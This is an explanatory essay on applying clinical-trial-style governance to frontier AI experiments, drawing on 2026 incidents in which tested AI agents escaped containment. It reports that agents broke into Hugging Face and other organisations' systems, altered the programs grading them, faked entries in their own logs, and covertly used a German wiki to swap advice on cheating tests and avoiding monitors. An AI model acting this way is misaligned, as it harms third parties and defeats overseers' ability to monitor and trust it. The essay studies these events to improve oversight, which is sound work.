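# Will AI developers adopt trial-style governance of their experiments voluntarily, or only when the law requires it?

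## What would it mean to govern an AI experiment like a clinical trial?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of data to write text and computer code and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody, including the company, can discover everything a new model will be able to do just by inspecting it. The company finds out by training, testing and using the model. Most of this work is harmless to outsiders, but some is not. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and reached another company's live systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a problem of institutions as much as of machines.

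Doctors and biologists have run hazardous experiments for much longer than AI developers have, and they now follow rules for doing so. A company that wants to test a new drug on people registers the trial before it starts, submits the plan to an ethics board, begins with a few volunteers, and reports injuries and results. Biologists who handle dangerous microbes use stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. Trial-style governance means applying rules of this kind to AI experiments. Whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, will adopt such rules before the law requires them depends partly on what the rules would demand in practice. That isn't obvious, because an AI model differs from a drug in important ways.

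### What counts as an AI experiment

An AI experiment is a training run, capability test or period of internal use involving an unreleased model whose behaviour the developer does not fully know beforehand.

A training run carries some risk before anyone uses the result. Few people would try to seize a drug that failed in development and use it for another purpose, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that algorithms lack this protection. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set by training, has the whole model. Developers also train models by letting them act as agents in practice environments, so a run can interact with other computers before it ends.

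Capability tests measure what a model can do, including the worst it can do. Testers often reduce the safeguards first, because a model's refusal to attack a computer reveals little about whether it could. The most informative tests therefore tend to be the most dangerous.

Internal use begins when employees put an unreleased model to work on the company's own code and research. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported a warning from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that laboratories have many times run models internally without safeguards. Of the three types, internal use looks least like a trial because it has no hypothesis or planned end, and often nobody in the company thinks of it as an experiment.

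### The parts of trial governance

Registration comes first. The people running a trial record its question, its method and its main outcome in a database before they enrol patients. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. An entry makes it hard to bury a trial that went badly, or to swap the original question for one that the data happen to answer well. (Most researchers began to register only after journals and legislators pressed them.)

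An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, then reads the protocol, which is the detailed plan of the trial, and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. Its members weigh the risk to participants against the likely benefit and check that participants will understand what they are agreeing to. The board's purpose is to prevent people who would gain from approval from making the decision themselves.

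Clinical trials expose more people to a drug with each phase, so that a toxic drug harms few of them. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in larger groups of patients.

While a large trial runs, an independent monitoring board reviews the accumulating data, which the investigators themselves often cannot see. The board works with stopping rules, which are set in advance and require the trial to halt if the drug is doing harm, or is working so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. Setting the rules in advance guards against false positives. If investigators apply the usual 5 per cent significance test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, a drug with no effect will appear to have one about 14 per cent of the time. Boards therefore ask for much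 stronger evidence at the early looks. Rules set in advance also help because people who have spent years on a drug find it hard to decide, mid-trial, that a bad sign is bad enough to stop the trial.

When a participant has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must tell the regulator. American rules allow 15 days, or 7 if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. When the trial ends, the investigators report the results, favourable or not, so that other doctors do not unknowingly repeat a failed treatment.

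Biology adds graded containment. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on how hazardous the microbe is. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and protective cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill when inhaled, so air flows into the laboratory and leaves only through filters. At level 4, for deadly agents that usually have no vaccine or treatment, workers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or reach into sealed cabinets through gloves. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also register them with the government and name the people with access, and how inspectors check what they declare. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't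 Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) sharply contrasts AI companies with virologists, who answer to their institutions, to local and federal authorities and sometimes to international rules.

Each of these parts has a plausible AI counterpart.

| Part | Purpose in medicine or biology | Possible counterpart for an AI experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nobody can hide the trial or change its question afterwards | An entry with an outside body before the run or test starts, giving the model version, the plan and the containment |
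| Ethics board | People with no stake in a yes make the decision | Reviewers from outside the project, preferably outside the company, who can refuse the plan |
| Phased exposure | Early mistakes hurt few people | An isolated machine, then a simulated network, then use by a small group of staff |
| Monitoring board and stopping rules | The trial halts even if its investigators would rather go on | A monitor with separate logs, an off-switch and a written list of events that trigger it |
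| Adverse-event reports | Regulators and other investigators learn of a danger early | Prompt notice to the affected party and the regulator, and a later account for the public |
| Results reporting | Failures stay on the record | Publication of every registered result, with dangerous details going to the regulator only |
| Biosafety levels | The barrier matches the hazard | Limits on network access, tools and access to the weights that tighten as the model's abilities grow |

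The person at risk in a drug trial has signed a consent form, but a company whose server an AI agent breaks into has not agreed to anything and probably does not know that the experiment exists. In this respect an AI experiment is more like work on a dangerous virus than a drug trial, and containment and outside review have to take the place of informed consent.

### A hacking test, from registration to published result

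Suppose a frontier developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a corporate network without human help. The ordinary version refuses such requests, so the testers use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse and switch off the filters that block dangerous output.

The developer files an entry with an outside registry before the first run. The entry identifies the exact version of the model, the tools it will have, the time and computation allowed for each attempt, the number of attempts, and the score that will count as a dangerous level of skill. Vaccaro asks for much of this from researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI agents, and also asks how they will treat refusals and how many variants they tried in pilot tests. A developer that counts a refusal as a failed attack, or that tries ten ways of instructing the model and registers the one that worked worst,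 can report a reassuring score without lying. The entry also needs a containment plan and stopping rules, which a template for credible results does not include.

A review panel reads the plan and asks whether the developer could answer the research question at less risk with a weaker model or a fake network. It also asks whose systems the agents could reach if the containment failed. In this example, the panel sends the plan back because the test machines have an internet connection for downloading software. The developer removes the connection and installs a local copy of the software.

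The test then proceeds in stages. The agent first attacks a single machine with known security holes and no network. Next it attacks a simulated company of a few dozen machines, cut off from everything else. The last stage is the only one in which many copies of the agent work at once and for days at a time. The panel sees the results of each stage before it allows the next.

Someone who does not report to the test team watches the traffic throughout. The logs are stored where the agents cannot alter them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the OpenAI agents recently changed the program that graded them and falsified records of their own activity. The stopping rules leave little to judgement. All runs stop after any attempt to contact an address outside the test network, any change to the scoring program, or any message between runs that should be separate.

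In the second stage, an agent finds a misconfigured gateway that the containment plan had missed and sends a request to a stranger's server. Under the rule, the whole experiment stops. Without it, an engineer might well have noted some odd traffic and carried on. Engineers at OpenAI saw part of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

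The developer then has to tell the server's owner about the breach within hours, because only the owner can check for damage. It gives the regulator a fuller account within days. It also tells the public that a breach happened, but perhaps not how it happened until the maker of the gateway has fixed the flaw. The review panel decides whether the test may resume behind better containment.

Some weeks later, the developer publishes the score against the threshold it had registered, and reports the halted stage and every departure from the plan. Working attack code goes only to the regulator and the makers of the vulnerable software. Even if the company has abandoned the model, the entry stays in the registry and the result is still due. Outsiders seldom get this much information now. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) complain that published safety claims about frontier models routinely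 lack the material needed to evaluate them, so the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible.

### Existing proposals

Several proposals cover parts of this sequence, and the best developed is the model registry. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed one in July 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a version in which a developer tells the government, in confidence, how large its model is, what data went into it, which safety tests it has run and what it knows about the risks. The model does not have to pass any test to be registered. Business customers do much of the enforcing because they face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for failing to check a new employee's right to work. If buyers keep checking the registry, a government can quickly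 halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

For governing experiments, the problem with these registries is their timing. Hadfield's registry applies to developers who want to deploy a model, and McKernon and colleagues also recommend registration before public deployment. They would include any model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields such as biological sequences or cyberattacks. They also considered earlier registration, which would give regulators more time. But developers could not yet report a model's final abilities, and they would have to file paperwork on many models they never deploy.

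McKernon and colleagues also observe that American regulators require registration of drugs before clinical trials, of pesticides before manufacture and of nuclear facilities from the design stage. They take the common principle to be that registration should come before something can harm the public. They grant that a model could do harm before deployment, through loss of control during testing or a leak of its weights, but they treat visibility into development as a long-term goal that would need far more government infrastructure. By their own principle, a hacking test with reduced safeguards already belongs in a registry. The worry about unreliable early information also weakens if the developer registers its plan for an experiment, because it knows that plan before it can describe the finished model. The enforcement does not carry over to internal experiments, which have no buyer who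 could refuse to deal with an unregistered developer.

In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Samuel Hill proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the medical registry, in which organisations would register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects. High-risk systems would have to meet preset thresholds before release. Because the registry would cover only releases, a company could run any number of dangerous tests without making an entry.

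Vaccaro's proposal does concern experiments, but its aim is sound science. Running one more variation of an AI experiment costs pennies and takes seconds, so researchers can try thousands and report the one they like. Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions that differed in the model, the instructions and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Researchers using the proposed template commit to their choices beforehand and separate tests of a hypothesis from open-ended exploration. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly holds that a randomised trial without preregistration and disclosure falls short even if its causal reasoning is sound. These measures don't protect bystanders, since an experiment with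 impeccable statistics can still lack a firewall.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. One of them involves reviewing the experiment itself. Organisations would register plans for monitored research with an outside authority and submit them for review, with ethics boards and the FDA's review of drug trials as precedents. This procedure is close to the one in the hacking example, but Scher assumes that governments have already agreed to forbid some research altogether. Safety researchers have also discussed a looser idea, an ethics board for AI experiments that companies could adopt as internal policy. The board would mainly consider how experimenters treat the AI systems, in case these have welfare, so it would need a different purpose to protect outsiders.

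The closest equivalent to a trial's monitoring board is the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues want inside each frontier laboratory. The supervisor would have an employee's access and independent funding, and could block certain steps, including starting a training run above a stated size and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent body to define what counts as a completed review before the review starts. They borrow this idea from medical preregistration, reasoning that a pass mark set afterwards shifts to fit the result.

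### Where the comparison with medicine strains

Carpenter and Ezell examined whether frontier AI could be regulated through approvals like those the FDA, the American drug regulator, gives to medicines. They found the fit poor but did not rule it out. They define approval regulation as the power to require tests combined with the power to decide, based on the results, whether a firm may proceed. Each power strengthens the other. Firms test in the prescribed way because they need approval, and a firm with more drugs in development wants to keep the regulator's good opinion. Trial-style governance without a veto would give firms much less incentive to comply.

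Part of their case is that AI models keep changing, unlike drugs. Data from thousands of patients concern the same molecule, but developers and customers keep altering AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. This is a serious problem for approving products, but it seems less serious for experiments, because researchers can register one version under one plan and file a new entry when either changes. For internal use, the problem is as serious as it is for products, because engineers may update a model every week and nobody declares the experiment open or closed.

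An AI experiment could also cause harms that nobody has listed. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have good statistics on it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list the ways a frontier model might do harm, let alone attach probabilities to them, and they note that tests favour scenarios people have already imagined. Supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. This matters for a stopping rule because the rule has to name an event. That is easy in a hacking test, where the event is traffic leaving the network, but much harder in a training run that may produce an ability nobody thought to measure.

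A model may also behave well because it is under test. Carpenter and Ezell raised this problem in 2024, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, concluded that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues count the problem among the places where older analogies fail, because an AI system, unlike a drug, can read the check and plan around it.

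The objection most relevant to voluntary adoption is that a regulator may not know an AI experiment exists. The FDA generally knows about a drug trial, because every drug under study needs an official investigational status, and hospitals and funding agencies know about the trial as well. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that an AI regulator might see a laboratory but only some of its tests, see the original model but not the modified one, or never learn that the laboratory exists. Large training runs are easier to detect than small experiments because they need data centres, whose operators can notice them. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight high-end AI chips provide, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. Many capability tests on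 a finished model probably need a similar amount. A registry of AI experiments would therefore depend on developers reporting their experiments honestly, unless someone with inside access can check.

Medicine falls short of the ideal even though the law governs its trials. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies, or 31 per cent. These commitments fall due after approval, when the regulator has already given up its strongest leverage, the power to withhold approval. Much the same problem arises when an AI developer promises to publish test results after it has released the model.

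### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Whether developers will accept such rules without compulsion depends on what counts as compulsion. The most clearly voluntary case is a company that binds itself when no law requires it and no legislator is threatening one. It may act from conviction or to reassure customers and staff, and it can drop the rule whenever it likes. A company may also adopt a rule because it expects a law and hopes to prevent it, soften it or be ready for it. This is called pre-emptive self-regulation, and it is voluntary only in that the law does not require it yet. Under a legal duty, an authority can punish the company for failing to comply.

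Contracts fit none of these neatly. A laboratory can refuse a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a training run, but once it signs, it has obligations to the other party. Rosenbacke and colleagues place contracts in the middle of a sequence that starts with publication, which one laboratory can manage alone, and ends with law. They expect such contracts to bind only willing laboratories, since a laboratory that faced losing years of work to a stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere.

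Purely voluntary adoption is hard to find in 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria (ARI 2026). Three states had passed statutes on safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Congress was considering bills, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. A developer that invites outside reviewers into its experiments under these conditions may be acting on principle or anticipating the next bill, and its announcement will read the same in either case. Principle is the more likely motive if the developer's rule goes beyond what any pending bill would require, and if the developer keeps the rule after the bill fails or when the rule delays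 a valuable model.

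## What happened when AI experiments escaped containment in 2026, and who made it public?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The companies mostly decided for themselves when to stop these experiments and whom to tell, so the cases are good evidence of what developers do voluntarily.

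### Eight weeks from warning to announcement

The chronology in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, starts well before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board, and the engineers on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

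A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out an internal software service. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or see what it meant, although colleagues had noticed it in May.

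The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff could tell that autonomous AI agents had done it, but did not know whose model the agents ran on. They had already reported the intrusion to the police. On 17 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a new alarm inside OpenAI led to an investigation that found a store of Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably the attackers, and it told the public on 21 July.

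| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face (20 July) | Days until OpenAI told the public (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 55 | 56 |
| A security alarm sounds and staff let the run continue | 27 June | 23 | 24 |
| Staff investigate the outage | 5 July | 15 | 16 |
| The breach of Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 9 | 10 |
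| OpenAI connects the breach to its own test | 20 July | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it knew what had happened. Nearly all of the eight weeks passed before then, while people in different parts of the company knew parts of what had happened. A duty to report that begins when the developer recognises an incident would therefore have changed very little. A rule that automatically halted work after forbidden internet access would probably have changed more. The training runs would have stopped in May, and somebody would have had to work out what the agents were doing before restarting them. Even that might not have prevented the breach, because the agents escaped again within days of the July repairs.

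OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, though its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". The company also estimates that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. They were not running on these tests. The estimate is for the monitors OpenAI uses now, which may be better than those available in July because the company has since worked on detecting this kind of behaviour.

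It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have gone public if Hugging Face had not done so first. OpenAI's own tools raised the alarm on 19 July, and its staff at first saw no link to Hugging Face, so they might well have found the breach unaided and warned the victim. But by the time OpenAI announced the breach, Hugging Face had published its notice, gone to the police and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records of the attack, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent.

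### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back, first to clear up questions about the data and then to fill gaps in it.

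METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted route, so they worked together to fool the program that would grade them. Their collaboration and the attack were meant to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

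Agents had faked entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. As far as the researchers could tell, the faked entries were all small experiments. This complicates any system of outside review, because reviewers usually have little evidence except the logs.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the warnings in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had and how they behaved. The researchers agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine whether the behaviour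 was part of a wider pattern.

Within those limits, the investigators had a good deal of access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact and let them question nine of its researchers. But it had locked away the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators could not query it. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, though METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marks in the text. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000.

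The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model. Copies of the same model had joined the attack. The researchers found that it made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could have lied to them without them noticing.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company chose both the investigators and what they saw. One of those investigators, Ajeya Cotra of METR, publicly agreed that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer such access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that groups like METR need to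 stay on good terms with the companies they examine. METR’s researchers acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

It was a useful precedent for studying how agents behave. But the most important question for trial-style governance is why staff who had seen the warnings let the experiments continue, and no outsider was allowed to investigate that. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, made the same complaint to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Almost everything the public knows about the missed signals comes from OpenAI.

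### The other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three occasions on which its models had broken into real organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding. Anthropic told the affected companies on a Monday and the public that Thursday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

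Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google broke into other companies. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) covers both cases. Meta came forward about a week after Anthropic, and Irregular traced Meta's incident to the problem Anthropic had already described. Google's model hacked three companies in May, and Google confirmed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

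| Incident | When the developer knew | Who made it public | What prompted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations hacked during tests | Week of 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records |
| Meta: one company hacked during a test | Early August at the latest | Meta, about a week after Anthropic | Probably Anthropic's account of the same fault |
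| Google: three companies hacked during a test in May | By the time of the newspaper's inquiry | Google, by late September | Questions from *The Wall Street Journal* |
| German wiki: agents used it as a message board from May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | The researchers' own search for stray agents |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal: breached on 19 June | 12 August at the latest | The prime minister, 24 September | OpenAI's email to the agency, then a call with its chief executive |

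OpenAI's silence is best documented in the case of the German wiki. In late August, two independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, by agents swapping advice on how to cheat in tests and avoid human monitors. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people told them that attempts to widen the company's internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

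OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the story appeared. It said it had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach but had classed the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that the models had failed to do what people intended. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment and promised to publish its own framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had already signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, but accepts that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into the code's categories. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it had received it. The regulator may therefore have known about the incident before the public did.

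In Australia, OpenAI told the government about a breach nearly three months after it happened, and the prime minister then made it public. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past runs. The company emailed the affected agency on 10 September, 29 days after recording the breach and 83 days after it happened, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody read the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained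 that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

### How voluntary was the disclosure?

Anthropic's case comes closest to voluntary disclosure. The company looked for incidents, found some that most of the victims had missed, and made them public within days. Nobody else appears to have been about to expose them. But Anthropic did this only after a rival's accident had shown what to look for, and when it would not be the only company to come forward.

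In the other cases, someone outside the developer knew all or much of the story before the public did. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, and *The Wall Street Journal* knew enough to question Google. Anthropic had described the fault behind Meta's incident. Von Arx and Slade Byrd had the wiki's edit history, and the Australian government had OpenAI's email. This suggests that the timing of disclosure depended heavily on what other people knew, though it doesn't prove that the developers would otherwise have kept quiet permanently.

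Developers have also volunteered failures without such pressure. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Anthropic revealed in April that an internal model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. The day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down an internal model that kept getting around its restrictions. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI later redeployed the model with new tests and better monitoring. Neither account mentions a break-in at another company, and admitting a failure that didn't involve one does a developer less harm and can even make it look careful.

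Asking OpenAI directly about other incidents yielded little information. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether the company knew of similar cases. According to Nolan, Ryan said it refused to answer. In a 28 July update to its original notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale, and mentioned a few accounts that its agents had accessed in other tests. Nothing in the update indicated that agents had spent about two months on a stranger's wiki, but it is unclear whether the people who wrote it knew about the wiki at that point.

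We can't tell from these cases how often developers disclose their failures, because we don't know how many failures there were. If the public heard about six of seven serious incidents in 2026, voluntary disclosure works fairly well, but if it heard about six of sixty, disclosure hardly works at all. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while", which suggests a higher total but not how high. On the day the wiki story broke, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that there were hints that agents had used many other wikis.

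The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anyone can read the edit history of a public wiki, but outsiders have no way to find a break-in that the target company never notices. If the developer doesn't notice either, it has nothing to disclose. Anthropic didn't find its three incidents until it had a reason to search its logs, and OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach almost eight weeks after it happened. A promise to disclose incidents is therefore worth little unless the developer also commits to searching its old runs for them.

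### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

Several security specialists think these escapes had more to do with weak defences than with the models' brilliance. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure. OpenAI's sandbox was connected to a service for downloading software, so in her view it was never truly sealed. She used to audit systems in nuclear plants, where engineers often physically disconnect critical machines from the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security professionals, also recommends long-standing precautions, such as isolating whatever runs code and keeping track of credentials. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques.

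This view fits the incidents at Anthropic and Meta very well. Their models had internet access that nobody had meant to give them, and a test machine without a working connection would have prevented all four break-ins, however skilled the model. Some of the victims had also neglected basic security. Google's model got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository.

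OpenAI has a better defence, since its agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The employee who spoke to Booth argued that no company can patch every hole that a creative model might find. That is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI watched these tests less closely than its ordinary work. The same employee said that the company carefully monitors the agents its staff use for coding, but by default did not monitor models under evaluation. Unlike a model's refusals, a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm would not have spoiled the measurement.

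Disconnecting the machines from the internet would not have worked for the German wiki or the Medicare portal, because the agents in both cases needed the web for their research tasks. A developer could let such agents read pages but not edit them, which would probably have protected the wiki. The Medicare breach would have been harder to prevent because the agent got in through a page meant for public queries. The developer would have needed a person or program to notice and intervene. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network agrees that containment should be stronger but warned Booth that even the best current practice may not contain more capable models.

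Basic controls would have stopped many of the known break-ins and made others slower and easier to spot. But they can also slow research. In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI announced strict new controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", and that probably helps explain why a company with so much money and expertise had not imposed such controls earlier.

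## Which trial-style rules have developers adopted without a legal duty?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted milder versions of several trial rules. OpenAI now has a timetable for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and monitors its experiments more closely. Both companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Neither appears to register experiments with an outside body beforehand, or to let an outsider forbid one. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined them in a much vaguer White House commitment.

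### Plans and registration

A safety case is the closest thing a frontier developer has to a trial protocol. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI uses the term for a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity, which may be training, testing, internal use or public release. The argument must include its assumptions, its uncertainties and any remaining risk. If staff write it before a hacking test, somebody has to explain in advance why the sandbox should hold.

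An entry in an outside registry can stop a company from quietly rewriting its plan or leaving out a bad result, but a safety case can't. In principles published on 22 September, OpenAI partly makes up for this by asking outside assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether staff followed its conditions, though assessors can check only the experiments they know about.

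Training, testing, internal use and release also resemble the phases of a drug trial, since each usually exposes more people or systems to the model. The developer decides when a model moves to the next stage, and outsiders have mostly become involved just before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists joint evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The riskiest training and internal use may be over by the time such a test takes place.

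### Outside reviewers without a veto

Before the July breach, METR had started to look at earlier stages. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR privately how they used and monitored AI. METR planned to repeat the exercise at intervals, whether or not a company had a release coming. It could publish only the private facts that the companies approved.

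The next step is embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

The arrangements that followed differ considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards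 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six staff; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | A few models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and transcripts |
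| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, which can use staff conversations only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently | A public report with no results about internal-only models |

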